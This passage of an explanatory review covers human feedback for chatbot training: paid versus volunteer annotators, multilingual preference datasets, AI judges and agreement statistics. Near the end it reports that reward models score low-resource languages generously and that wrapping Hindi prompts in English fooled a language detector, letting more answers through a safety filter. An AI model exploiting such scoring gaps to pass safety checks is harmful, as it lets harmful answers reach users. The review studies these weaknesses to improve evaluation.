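| Source of bachelor's degree | 87% | 78% |

The two groups did equally well when the answer was easy to find, but paid workers made more mistakes when they had to search further or know the subject. Some confused artificial intelligence with machine learning, and others copied the wrong year from a professor's web page.

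But the groups didn't do exactly the same task. Each paid worker had to find a missing professor at an assigned university and fill in a whole row, while visitors could correct a single cell they knew was wrong. Among people who answered a separate survey, visitors rated their own knowledge of computer science at 3.8 out of 5, and the paid groups rated theirs between 2.4 and 2.9. The 20-point gap therefore includes the advantages of knowing the field and choosing one's own question. Gandhi and colleagues summarise two earlier studies that also found better work from unpaid people on difficult tasks. In one of them, paid and unpaid people did about equally well at simple image labelling.

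None of the three comparisons directly tested crowding out by paying a random half of people who were already willing to volunteer. The results show that volunteers often do better work, but not that paying them would have made it worse.

### Knowing when to stop

One advantage of unpaid work is that people who are bad at it tend to leave. *Quizz* (2015) describes a system that gathered knowledge by offering the public quizzes on specialised subjects. Unpaid players who didn't know a subject usually dropped out. The researchers also hired people, some at 5 cents a question and others at $5 to $15 an hour. Both groups also received a bonus based on their total score. Most of these workers weren't experts, but they kept submitting poor answers. Paying by the hour was no better than paying per question in this respect.

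Project organisers can encourage unsuitable volunteers to leave sooner. Lyons and Zhang (2019), in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, ran an experiment on Zooniverse, the platform that hosts Planet Hunters. Some visitors saw a message stressing either what the project would achieve or how their labour contributed to it. According to *Research as Leisure*, another account of the experiment, both messages reduced the number of people who took part and raised the quality of the contributions. This is probably because the messages helped people judge whether the task suited them.

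Paid workers sometimes stop for similar reasons. When Mao and colleagues asked workers why they had quit, a significant share said they weren't sure they were doing a good job. Some cared about giving the researchers good data, while others feared the researchers would reject their work and so lower the approval rate that customers use to choose workers. Close monitoring therefore had at least one good effect, giving unsure people a reason to stop. But Munir and colleagues concluded that it can also discourage workers in insecure jobs from answering honestly.

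### Higher pay, purpose and bonuses

Higher pay usually leads people to do more work, but not better work. At Drafty, edits were 79% accurate at $8 an hour, 76% at $12 and 73% at $16. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that higher pay helped. Mao and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people completed more tasks when they were paid more per task, but the quality of their work did not improve.

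One of these was a 2011 experiment by Rogstadius and colleagues, who also varied the apparent purpose of the work. Some Mechanical Turk workers saw a task from a for-profit company and others saw one from a non-profit. The results suggested that people did better work when they thought it would help others. Similarly, in a 2013 study that Gandhi and colleagues cite, people who found their task meaningful worked for longer, and those who thought it was useless gave poorer answers.

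Wallace and colleagues estimated how much pay people would give up for more interesting work. They had 121 people, some paid workers and some visitors, choose between hypothetical tasks that differed in pay, length, purpose and other respects. For paid workers, making a boring task interesting made up for a pay cut from $16 to about $13 an hour. In both groups, people whose edits had all been correct cared less about pay and more about the nature of the task. This is a correlation, and knowing the subject could have made people both more interested and more accurate.

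Bonuses for good work have a better record than higher basic pay. Mao and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which rewards and penalties tied to performance improved quality. Another experiment tested 14 schemes, and the two that worked best made each worker's pay depend on other workers' answers.

A developer can safely reward accuracy when there is an answer key, but preference data usually has none, and a bonus for matching other annotators is risky. If 70% of annotators prefer answer A, someone who prefers B is more likely to earn the bonus by voting for A. If everyone follows this reasoning, agreement goes up and the dataset loses the minority view. People who treat disagreement as error might accept that loss, but for perspectivists it would defeat the purpose of collecting the ratings.

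### Applying the results to chatbot answers

The tasks in these experiments were finding dips in graphs, recognising patterns in photographs, correcting records and answering quiz questions. The researchers could check the answers or ask experts to settle them. Parts of judging a chatbot's answer are similar. Checking whether it gives the right date for a law is much like finding the year a professor joined a university, and the Drafty results suggest that people will often get such dates wrong if they don't know where to look.

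Piecework probably has the same effect on this kind of checking. Reading two long answers and looking up their claims takes time, so a worker paid a fixed amount per comparison has a reason to skip the checking. Skipping it would lead to more votes for confident, well-formatted answers, which Hosking and colleagues found crowdworkers were already inclined to trust.

Questions of tone or taste, such as whether a reply is too warm, have no answer key, so researchers can't compare the accuracy of paid annotators and volunteers on them. Researchers could have the same people rate the same answers again, but that would test only the reliability of the ratings, not their validity.

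Choosing one's own task also brings a different advantage on Arena and compar:IA than it did on Drafty. Drafty's visitors edited facts they knew, while visitors to the other two sites often ask about things they don't know. They do know what they wanted from the answer, which hired experts have to guess even if they know the subject.

### What volunteers reported

Kilcher and colleagues surveyed OpenAssistant's volunteers and received 270 replies.

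| Statement | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| Overall, they were glad to have contributed | 96% |
| It was clear what to do and how to contribute | 81% |
| The tasks were enjoyable and engaging | 62% |
| The messages they rated were of really high quality | 59% |
| The tasks were repetitive | 41% |

For 41% of respondents, this was their first contribution to a community project. Their reasons for taking part varied widely. Although 96% were glad, only 62% enjoyed the tasks, which suggests that many valued the project more than the tasks themselves.

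The survey probably makes the volunteers look happier than they were. The team announced it on the project's Discord chat server, where active contributors were more likely to reply and people who had got bored and left were unlikely to see it. Only about 2% of the project's volunteers responded. The survey also measured how satisfied volunteers were rather than how carefully they worked, and a person can enjoy rating messages without checking the facts in them.

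Aya's volunteers often had a personal reason to care. Singh and colleagues describe people who wanted their languages to have a place in digital life, including some who wrote examples with their grandparents. Telugu speakers added as many poems as they could find in a traditional form that chatbots barely understood. The volunteers were unpaid, but the organisers mailed gifts to committed ones where the post allowed it.

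Volunteers contributed on only five days on average over the year-long project. They tended to be most active just after joining, and only a small group stayed throughout. Such brief participation suits a project that needs many people to supply a poem or a local recipe, but it is less suitable for work that takes a week to learn, since the average volunteer would leave at about the time the training ended.

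### Whether the Aya Score raised quality

Aya's original points system rewarded people for how much they contributed. Halfway through the project, the team added the Aya Score, which was based on how other contributors rated a person's examples. Volunteers then contributed more, and their answers became noticeably longer.

The guidance that came with the score urged volunteers to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. This was sensible, because a model trained on one-word answers will tend to give one-word answers. But it means the increase in length is partly a result of volunteers following the guidance, and doesn't by itself show that quality improved.

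Singh and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.27 between an example's length and how often reviewers approved of it, so differences in length account for about 7% (0.27²) of the variation in approval. Even if length caused the approval, lengthening an example by one standard deviation would raise its approval by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Part of the correlation may come from the guidance, since the reviewers were contributors themselves and had also learned that full answers were better.

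Other evidence also suggests that Aya's volunteers did good work. Reviewers approved of about 81% of the project's original examples, compared with about 50% of those from xP3, an older dataset that applied templates to existing data. These reviewers came from the same community as the writers, so they may have been generous, but generosity alone is unlikely to explain a 31-point gap. A better test of the score would be to mix examples from before and after the score was introduced and show them to fluent speakers who had never seen the guidance. They would need to compare examples of similar length, or length would influence the result again.

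The Drafty survey is another reason to be cautious about scores and leaderboards, because reputation points and badges put off both paid and unpaid participants. However, the participants were making hypothetical choices, and Aya's leaderboards may have worked better because people could filter them by language and see what other speakers were doing.

### Paid work in 2026

Hired people still rate many chatbot answers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several possible responses. Under the instructions, responses should give accurate help in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors also check that the model doesn't flatter users or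 present itself as human.

Writing the summary is a useful safeguard because it makes contractors think about the request before they judge the answers, but it doesn't confirm that they have guessed its meaning correctly. Careful people can also easily disagree about what a phrase such as "appropriately warm" means.

A union survey suggests that many workers don't get the time or training they need. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Communications Workers of America produced with TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Among workers given an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Workers also complained of unclear evaluation standards.

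The respondents' median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks to appear, and only 30% of respondents were paid for that time. Someone on the median who waits three unpaid hours a week actually earns about $13.60 an hour.

The union campaigns on these issues, and workers with grievances may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages may not hold for the whole workforce. The survey also asked workers whether their work suffered but didn't measure its quality. But the complaint about time fits the planet experiment, in which the fastest group missed the most.

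Some contractors have responded to the pressure or boredom by using AI. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that "tons" in a group of thousands had been caught. Another, who had used AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, wanted "a little boost" and had felt no joy in the work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

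A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. One such person does little harm in a large dataset. If 1% of all votes came from people who always picked the worse answer, the better answer's edge would shrink by only 2%. One such person would do more damage in a narrow subject where they supplied a large share of the ratings.

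These accounts show that AI use and sabotage happen, but not how often. Dismissals are a poor guide too, because they depend on who gets caught. Internal instructions tell reviewers to look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work, and not to use AI-detection software, which the instructions call unreliable. Such judgements will sometimes be wrong. If 10% of contractors used AI, and reviewers correctly suspected 80% of them but also suspected 5% of everyone else, more than a third of the people under suspicion would be innocent.

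The 2023 study that The Next Web cites measured a rate of up to 46%, but that is the top of a range for Mechanical Turk, which has since closed. The figure isn't a reliable estimate for specialist contractors in 2026, who have much better AI tools but also risk losing their jobs.

If many annotators use AI, it could make the data look better. In Jin and colleagues' study of Chinese answers, AI judges agreed with each other more than people did. Based on the midpoints of the study's ranges, if half the annotators in a group secretly copied such judges, agreement between two randomly chosen annotators would rise from 78% to about 84%. A developer who used agreement to measure quality would conclude that the annotators had become more careful.

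## Which languages human feedback covers

Recruitment also determines which languages get any human feedback. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote in 35 languages, but the message counts published with the dataset are very uneven. English accounts for about 45% of the messages and Spanish for 27%. Twenty-two languages have fewer than 1,000 messages each, and Slovak has 19. Catalan has more than three times as many messages as Arabic. Bengali, one of the most widely spoken languages in the world, has 82 messages, compared with 947 for Basque.

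English was likely to lead because the project began in an English-speaking community of open-source programmers. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large Spanish share to publicity from prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning. In their acknowledgements, they thank one presenter, Carlos Santana, for promoting the site to Spanish speakers on a large scale. Similar promotion by a popular presenter in Bengali would have made the dataset very different, even though the project would still have covered 35 languages.

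Aya covers 65 languages and has no such dominant pair. Its largest language, Malagasy, has 14,597 examples (7% of the total). The smallest, Kurdish, has 79, and the organisers required at least 50 to include a language. Singh and colleagues report a median of 15 annotators per language, but in 12 languages the five most active people wrote all the examples, and Zulu and Sindhi each relied on one person.

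### An effective number of annotators

Even the number of annotators can mislead if a few of them do most of the work. A better measure is the effective number of annotators,

*N* = 1 / Σ *s*ᵢ²

where *s*ᵢ is annotator *i*'s share of the work. If five people contribute equally, *N* is 5. If their shares are 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%, then

*N* = 1 / (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 1 / 0.415 ≈ 2.4

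The shares are squared to measure how much annotators' personal leanings average out. Suppose each annotator has a leaning, such as a preference for formal answers, and these leanings are independent and equally variable. The dataset's overall leaning is their average, weighted by each annotator's share of the work. Its variance is one annotator's variance multiplied by Σ *s*ᵢ², the same as if 2.4 people had contributed equally.

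Recruiting more people helps little if one person still writes most of the data. If that person's share stays at 60%, *N* can't exceed 1 / 0.36, or about 2.8, however many others split the rest. *N* is 1 for Aya's Zulu and Sindhi data, and at most 5 for the 12 languages in which five people wrote everything.

The same formula gives an effective number of languages. OpenAssistant's 35 languages come to about 3.6.

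Data with a low *N* can still be good. A model can learn grammar from the writing of one careful Zulu speaker, but one person can't show what Zulu speakers in general want from an assistant, or where they disagree. *N* can also be too high, because annotators who recruited each other may share habits that the formula treats as independent.

### Why some languages attracted volunteers

Malagasy is a low-resource language, with little digital text and few datasets, yet it received the most contributions in Aya. Singh and colleagues say the uneven turnout needs more research and suggest three possible reasons for it: people in some places have less free time to volunteer, cultures differ in their beliefs about sharing data, and some speakers feel more strongly than others that current technology serves their language badly.

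The last reason fits Malagasy, whose volunteer representative planned to use the data for voice-to-text apps to help speakers who can't read. But this reason can't be enough by itself, since speakers of Zulu and Sindhi also lack good technology and each language attracted only one writer.

Personal networks probably explain more of the coverage. Someone has to tell speakers that a project exists and persuade them to join, as Santana did for OpenAssistant. The Burmese team began with 35 motivated volunteers, who withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar. The Armenian representative also had to leave because of a conflict.

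Access also matters, as Aya's early reliance on Discord accounts showed. Power outages and unstable connections cut some volunteers' meetings short. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from one project, and nobody has tested the explanations by making the same recruitment effort in several languages.

Even a language with many annotators can rely mostly on non-native speakers. English had 130 annotators in Aya, the most of any language, but it was a second language for 95 of them.

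### Preference data in languages other than English

Coverage is even thinner for preference data, since Aya's examples include no rejected answers. Of the earlier general-purpose preference datasets that Wang and colleagues compared with their own HelpSteer3 in 2025, only OpenAssistant was multilingual.

| Dataset | Size | Languages | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual portion | 8,063 comparisons | 13, with Chinese at 30% | Hired fluent speakers |
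| MENLO | 6,423 pairs | 47 language varieties | Hired native speakers |
| IndoPref | 4,099 pairs | Indonesian | Two groups of native speakers |
| TaP | 261,874 pairs | Chinese | GPT-4 |

The mix of languages in HelpSteer3 follows their frequency in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared before April 2023. The dataset therefore favours languages whose speakers were already using ChatGPT. It includes no language native to India or Africa. Indonesian makes up 2.1% of the multilingual portion, or about 170 comparisons. Annotators had to justify each choice in English, which excluded anyone who could judge a Korean answer well but not write about it in English.

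*INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) aims to address the lack of human feedback in Indonesian, which has more than 200 million speakers. Fluent speakers prepared 522 prompts, some from scratch and others from school materials, websites and articles. Five models answered each prompt. Two groups of native speakers scored every answer for relevance and fluency and picked a favourite, and the researchers turned these judgements into 4,099 pairs. Because the pairs share 522 prompts, they cover far fewer than 4,099 situations. The researchers acknowledge that they had few annotators, from a narrow range of backgrounds.

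Meta's dataset, described in *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), is much broader, covering 47 language varieties with about 137 pairs each. These include several kinds of English, Spanish and Portuguese, as well as languages such as Hindi written in Latin letters, so there are fewer than 47 separate languages. Annotators judged fluency, tone, local tone and local factual accuracy, with about ten annotators per variety for each quality.

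MENLO's prompts began as English templates with blanks for a country, nationality or holiday. One template is a question about how to politely request a second helping at a family gathering. Native speakers from each region translated the templates and filled in the blanks. This makes the answers depend on local customs, but the method can miss questions that would only occur to someone who lives in the region.

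*Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) combined 4,885 samples in 14 languages from HelpSteer3 and CARE, another dataset annotated by native speakers. About 13% of the samples on regional knowledge were in a language from a different region. A dataset can therefore include questions about a place but none in its language, or the reverse.

### Translating English preferences

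The cheapest way to cover another language is to translate English comparisons and keep their labels. The developer then assumes that speakers of the other language would prefer the same answers that annotators preferred in English.

*MuRating* (2025) gives the best argument for translating comparisons rather than scores. Translation can easily change an answer's tone enough to turn a 4 into a 3, but the comparison is still a valid training example as long as the better answer remains better. *MuRating* applied this to document quality, which is an easier case than answers to personal or cultural questions because clear writing tends to remain clear in translation.

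Translation can also make a question unanswerable. Singh and colleagues describe an English prompt that asks which is a species of fish, "Bleak or Weary". An automatic system translated the options into Spanish as the words for "discouraged" and "tired", so neither was a fish. Professional editors corrected the error, but only in the six languages they worked on. A model may also learn to imitate the unnatural phrasing of translated text, which Jin and colleagues call "translationese". Translation also spreads existing mistakes. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CM-Align* that some English answers are poor, and that using them as references can mislead training in every other language.

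Average accuracy can hide these failures. Suppose that 5% of comparisons concern local matters such as law, food or manners, and that the English label is wrong for all of them in the new language and right for all the others. A developer who checks a random sample will find that about 95% of the labels are right, but the model will still learn the wrong preferences on local matters.

Translated tests are unlikely to reveal what translated feedback misses, because they leave out the same local questions. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reviewed 242 datasets for evaluating models. Counting each language in each dataset separately, only about 35% to 40% of cases involved native data, and the share was lowest for the most under-resourced languages. A developer can train on translated preferences, test on translated questions and get a good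 result without learning how the model handles local questions.

### Relying on transfer between languages

A developer can also train on preferences in one language and hope they carry over to others. This could plausibly work if the model already handles several languages, since a preference for clear steps or honest admissions of doubt doesn't depend on English words. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) uses an English-aligned model to transfer preferences to Spanish, Russian, German and French, with 3,000 machine-translated prompts. All four are European languages with plenty of text online, so they are an easy test.

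IndoPref offers better evidence for transfer because its prompts aren't translations. It tested how well twelve models could predict which answer people had preferred. R3 14B, a reward model with no special training in Indonesian, was right 71.9% of the time, compared with 74.3% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models did much worse on prompts that asked for a translation, and six of them were right less than half the time. Judging a translation requires close knowledge of both languages, which matters much less when judging an answer to a maths problem.

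Whitehouse and colleagues got a less favourable result in MENLO when they trained an AI judge on only the English part of their data and tested it on all 47 language varieties. The judge's performance fell, and they concluded that English-only training was insufficient. Earlier work they cite found that English reward models transferred strongly to other languages, but that work used M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench. The two results are compatible if general standards of quality transfer well but local standards don't.

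Mixing languages within a comparison can also cause problems. *CroCo* (2026) trained models on their own answers in seven languages, with the preferred and rejected answers in different languages. Training worked best when the prompt was in the same language as the preferred answer. When the prompt was in the language of the rejected answer, results got worse in six of the seven languages, by up to 4.7 points in French. Such pairs may teach a model not to reply in the user's language.

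Some data in the target language can help a lot. *CAPO* (2025) reports gains of 16% to 33% in reward accuracy from a small training set for each language, built from existing human corrections of machine translations. But this method can't be applied to languages without such corrections, and the paper leaves many languages unstudied.

### Using AI judges

AI judges can label text in almost any language, so a dataset can easily cover many languages. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained small scoring models on about 564,000 items in 107 languages, all labelled by GPT-4.1, but their human-labelled test covers six languages. TaP has 261,874 Chinese pairs, about 15 times as many as the largest human-labelled Chinese set that Jin and colleagues list, but GPT-4 judged all of them, so they effectively have one annotator.

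On MENLO, AI judges from 2025 fell well short of people. Without special training, the best of eight correctly predicted 59% of the time whether annotators had preferred the first answer, preferred the second or rated them equal. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Training on MENLO raised the best result to about 63%.

After training, one small judge model was right 82% of the time in Turkish and 38% in Bangladeshi Bengali. Most of the spread across the 47 language varieties could be due to chance, because the test had only about 38 pairs per variety, giving each percentage a margin of error of about 16 points. If the judge were equally good in every variety, chance alone would typically produce results from about 42% to 78%. The differences also didn't closely follow how well-resourced the languages were.

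Before training, the judge was worse at grading local factual accuracy than tone, with F1 scores of 22.5 and 43, averaged over the five possible grades. Training improved its grading of tone, but its grading of local facts barely improved and sometimes got worse. A judge that doesn't know which dishes people prepare for a regional holiday can't learn them from a scoring guide. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest giving judges a search tool.

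They then used a trained judge as the reward model to train another model. They left out local facts because the judge was so poor at them. Native speakers of ten better-resourced languages compared the model's answers from before and after this training, and so did a second AI judge.

| | Human raters | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| New model better | 56% | 70% |
| New model worse | 35% | 10% |
| Average gain on a five-point scale | 0.36 | 0.86 |

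Ratings from both humans and the AI judge improved, but the AI judge's ratings improved more than twice as much. The researchers suspect that AI judges reward exaggerated imitations of native style. A developer who relied on the AI judge alone would have greatly overestimated the gain, even in languages where models do well.

A judge that reliably picks the better answer can still score the same content differently in different languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four AI judges and four reward models the same content in 23 languages. On a five-point scale, the judges' average scores differed by up to about half a point between languages. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web (rank correlation −0.81).

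In the safety data, one reward model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But when the researchers accepted every answer that scored above a single cutoff, 23% of the English answers passed and 67% of the Ukrainian ones did. This is possible under the Bradley–Terry formula because adding the same amount to every Ukrainian score would change none of the comparisons, though it would let more of the harmful Ukrainian answers through a safety filter.

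One possible remedy is to set a separate cutoff for each language, but this relies on software to recognise the language. When the researchers wrapped Hindi prompts in English text, a language detector labelled 44% of the mixed prompts as English. English had the lower cutoff, so the share of answers that passed rose from 50% to 75%.

These results provide little evidence about lower-resource languages such as Zulu or Sindhi. Zhou and colleagues found that the models scored Hindi and Arabic generously, among other languages. Aya's classification lists those two as high-resource and Hebrew as mid-resource. The test content was also translated, so the results don't show how the models judge local questions.

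*M-GATE* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for low-resource languages. On 100 items, the average score from three AI judges correlated at about 0.8 with the average from three people, no weaker than for high-resource languages. But correlation doesn't measure whether one set of scores is consistently higher than the other. The AI judges scored about 0.3 points lower than people in the two better-resourced groups of languages, with no difference in the low-resource group. Relative to people, the AI judges were therefore more generous in low-resource languages, as expected from Zhou and colleagues' results. The human raters' own standards may also have differed between languages.

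*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's scores for a language tutor's answers with those of native speakers in ten African languages. GPT-5.2 was mostly harsher, and the gaps were larger in Yoruba and Zulu than in languages such as Amharic and Somali. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhou and colleagues, who compared a model's scores in one language with its scores in another. A model could score answers more generously in Zulu than in English and still give lower scores than Zulu speakers do.

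Researchers often skip such checks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers on AI judges in a major archive of language research, but only 33 of those papers used the judges to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most of the 33 relied on a single judge, and only one combined several judges' verdicts. The survey concludes that researchers tend to trust AI judges too much in these settings.

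*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends testing both the judge and its instructions in each language before use. In IndoPref, translating the judge's instructions into Indonesian lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 69.8% to 63.5% but barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Testing a judge takes far fewer human ratings than building a training set. About 320 independent comparisons are enough to measure an accuracy near 70% to within 5 percentage points. They still have to come from enough speakers of the language. If Aya's only Zulu writer supplied all 320, the test would measure only how well the judge predicts that person's choices.

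## Whether agreement can be compared across languages

Agreement is hard to compare across languages, even when a project has several speakers of each. Bhalerao and colleagues had three people per language score questions and answers that models had drawn from long videos of career and life advice. Average agreement (AC2) was 0.67 in Romanian, 0.37 in Chinese, 0.28 in English and 0.26 in Hindi. Each language had its own videos, so the Romanian annotators may have agreed most because they were the most careful or because they had the easiest material.

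### Five reasons for a gap

The simplest explanation for the differences in agreement is that annotators judged different items in each language. The English videos were about research and academic careers, while the Romanian ones were conversations with authors, coaches and athletes. Each language's sample came from only five videos, so one confusing speaker could affect a fifth of it. The transcription software also makes more mistakes in Hindi (a 16.9% error rate) than in English (9.3%), and the Hindi annotators sometimes noticed them.

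Agreement may also differ because the answers are better in one language. Baiamonte and colleagues had two annotators per language decide whether machine-written image captions were accurate. They accepted 97% of the Spanish captions and 79% of the French ones, and their agreement, measured by AC1, was 0.98 in Spanish and 0.68 in French. Annotators have less to disagree about when captions are good, but two people who accepted captions at random at these rates would also score about 0.93 in Spanish and 0.51 in French, a wider gap than the one observed.

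Annotators in one language may be more willing to choose the label "good", so label frequencies can differ between languages even when quality doesn't. Kappa and AC1 can then rank the same languages in opposite orders because of the kappa paradox.

Differences in how people use rating scales have a similar effect. Suppose one group uses all five points of a scale equally often and another uses only 3 and 4, also equally often. By chance alone, two people in the first group would match 20% of the time and two in the second 50%, so using fewer points raises raw agreement. But it can lower weighted kappa. If annotators compress their real judgements into half the range while their random errors stay the same size, a weighted kappa of 0.5 falls to 0.2.

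A word such as "helpful" may not mean the same thing in every language. In English it describes both useful advice and a person who is willing to help, while German has separate words for these, *hilfreich* and *hilfsbereit*. Annotators whose form used *hilfsbereit* might reward an eager tone, and they could still agree closely with each other.

### When most translations pass

*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) tested ten translation systems on film and television dialogue. Native speakers answered yes-or-no questions about the translations, such as whether a line used a polite form of Korean. Three people per language answered a shared set of about 200 questions in Indonesian, Bengali and Korean. The first two rows of this table are the published figures, and the others are calculated from them.

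| | Indonesian | Bengali | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 70.0% | 68.6% | 77.2% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.093 | 0.125 | 0.280 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 67% | 64% | 68% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| If one annotator said "no", chance that another did | 28% | 33% | 42% |

The sample deliberately included translations that an AI judge had marked as failing, but the annotators said "yes" about four times out of five. The Indonesian annotators agreed with each other 3 percentage points more often than chance would predict, out of a possible 33, and the Korean annotators 9 points more often, out of a possible 32. If "yes" and "no" had been equally common, the same raw agreement would have given kappas of 0.40 in Indonesian, 0.37 in Bengali and 0.54 in Korean.

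Bengali also has a higher kappa than Indonesian, but lower raw agreement and AC1. Haznitrama and Oh rightly argue that the low kappas don't show that people answered at random. But these labels are a poor guide to which translations failed. The last row shows that when one Indonesian annotator rejected a translation, another rejected it only 28% of the time, compared with 21% by chance.

Korean has the highest agreement on every measure, but this doesn't show that the Korean annotators were more careful. Each group judged different translations against different questions, and politeness may be easier to check in Korean because the grammar marks it explicitly. The annotators couldn't see the original line. They marked 8% of their answers as unsure in Indonesian, 11% in Korean and 14% in Bengali.

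### A kappa of zero

*I play of the cello* (Nakai, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALQUE, a test of whether models carry English phrasing into other languages. French speakers say "Je joue du violoncelle", literally "I play of the cello", and a model that prefers "Je joue le violoncelle" is copying English. To check the labels, two native speakers of each language compared 50 pairs of sentences like these.

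In both Portuguese and Japanese, annotators agreed with each other on 86% of pairs when asked whether the native phrasing was better. Kappa was lower for Portuguese (0.45) than for Japanese (0.61) because the Portuguese labels were more one-sided.

An extra set of 50 Japanese pairs compared native phrasing with phrasing borrowed from languages other than English. The first annotator had picked the pairs because the native version was better, and so gave all 50 the same label. The second annotator agreed on 35. Chance agreement is therefore 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3, or 0.7, the same as the raw agreement, so kappa is 0. It would also have been 0 if the second annotator had agreed on 5 pairs or 49. The two annotators agreed on whether the preference was strong for 86% of the same pairs, with a kappa of 0.70. The kappa of 0 is a result of how the researchers chose the sentences, so it can't be used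 to judge how well the annotators knew Japanese.

### Designs for a fairer comparison

Giving every group the same content rules out the first explanation and much of the second. Switzerland publishes its voting brochures in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 38,000 speakers. *Swiss4Arg* (Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues, 2026) divided the arguments from 53 votes into 2,881 segments with the same meaning in all four languages. Three native speakers of each language labelled every segment as a claim, a premise (a reason that supports or attacks a claim) or neither.

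Because the segments match across languages, the researchers could calculate one Krippendorff's alpha for all 12 people, which was 0.548. Within languages, it was 0.685 for German, 0.662 for French, 0.624 for Romansh and 0.463 for Italian. They could also compare each Italian annotator with the French and German ones. One Italian annotator agreed poorly with almost everyone, with an alpha as low as 0.23, and used the "claim" label unusually often. Another agreed closely with French and German speakers. The low Italian score therefore comes mainly from one person. If each language had used different texts, the researchers might have concluded that Italian arguments were harder to classify.

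German and French annotators agreed across languages about as well as they did within their own, with alphas between 0.63 and 0.74. This is good evidence that annotators can apply the same task consistently in different languages, at least when classifying arguments in carefully edited official texts. The result may apply less well to chatbot ratings, because judging whether a chatbot is warm enough depends more on local manners, and chatbot answers rarely have official translations.

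Bilingual annotators offer another control, because strictness and understanding of the task stay roughly constant when the same person judges both versions of an answer. Haznitrama and Oh wanted annotators who were fluent in both languages but couldn't find them for all 12 translation directions. Bilingual people may also have different tastes from those who speak only one of the languages, and they may remember their first verdict.

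A cheaper option is to give every group the same reference examples. Conrad and colleagues trained all 12 annotators together in a one-hour workshop, using an English translation of one brochure. A project could also mix a few translated answers into every group's work without pointing them out. If the translations were equally good and Korean annotators scored them half a point lower than Indonesian annotators did, a likely explanation would be that the Korean annotators were stricter. Examples that come with the right answer help to train annotators, but they can't be used to measure how annotators would have judged without them.

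### Agreement between two annotator pools

Researchers often judge an agreement score against fixed bands from 1977, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, call such thresholds unreasonable for crowd work on subjective questions. They propose having a second pool of annotators label the same items, then measuring agreement between the pools:

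cross-kappa = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

This has the same form as Krippendorff's alpha, but each pair contains one rating from each pool. *D*ₒ is the average distance between paired ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average distance across all pairs.

Suppose everyone in one pool labels four answers good, good, bad, bad, while everyone in the other labels them good, bad, good, bad. Raters within each pool agree perfectly, but the two pools disagree on two of the four answers, so *D*ₒ is 0.5. If ratings are paired across pools regardless of which answer they belong to, half the pairs also differ, so *D*ₑ is 0.5 and cross-kappa is 0.

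Cross-kappa will also be low if the annotators within each pool are inconsistent. To allow for this, Wong and colleagues divide it by the pools' internal agreement:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the kappas within each pool. A value near 1 means that the two pools would give items similar average ratings if each had enough annotators.

They tested this on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, made by people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur.

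| Emotion | Pools | Kappa within each pool | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

For contentment, each city looks fairly reliable on its own, but agreement between the two was no better than chance. People in the two cities may have seen different feelings in the same faces, or used the word "contentment" for different expressions. The statistic can't show which explanation is right, but comparing the two cities' internal kappas would not have revealed the problem at all.

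The normalised figure for awe warrants more caution because it is the cross-kappa divided by 0.12, so an error of only 0.03 in the cross-kappa would change it by 0.25.

### Measurement invariance and scale habits

Survey researchers have a name for what a fair comparison requires. A question has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying opinion have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. A simple model of a rating is

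score = *a* + *b* × opinion + error

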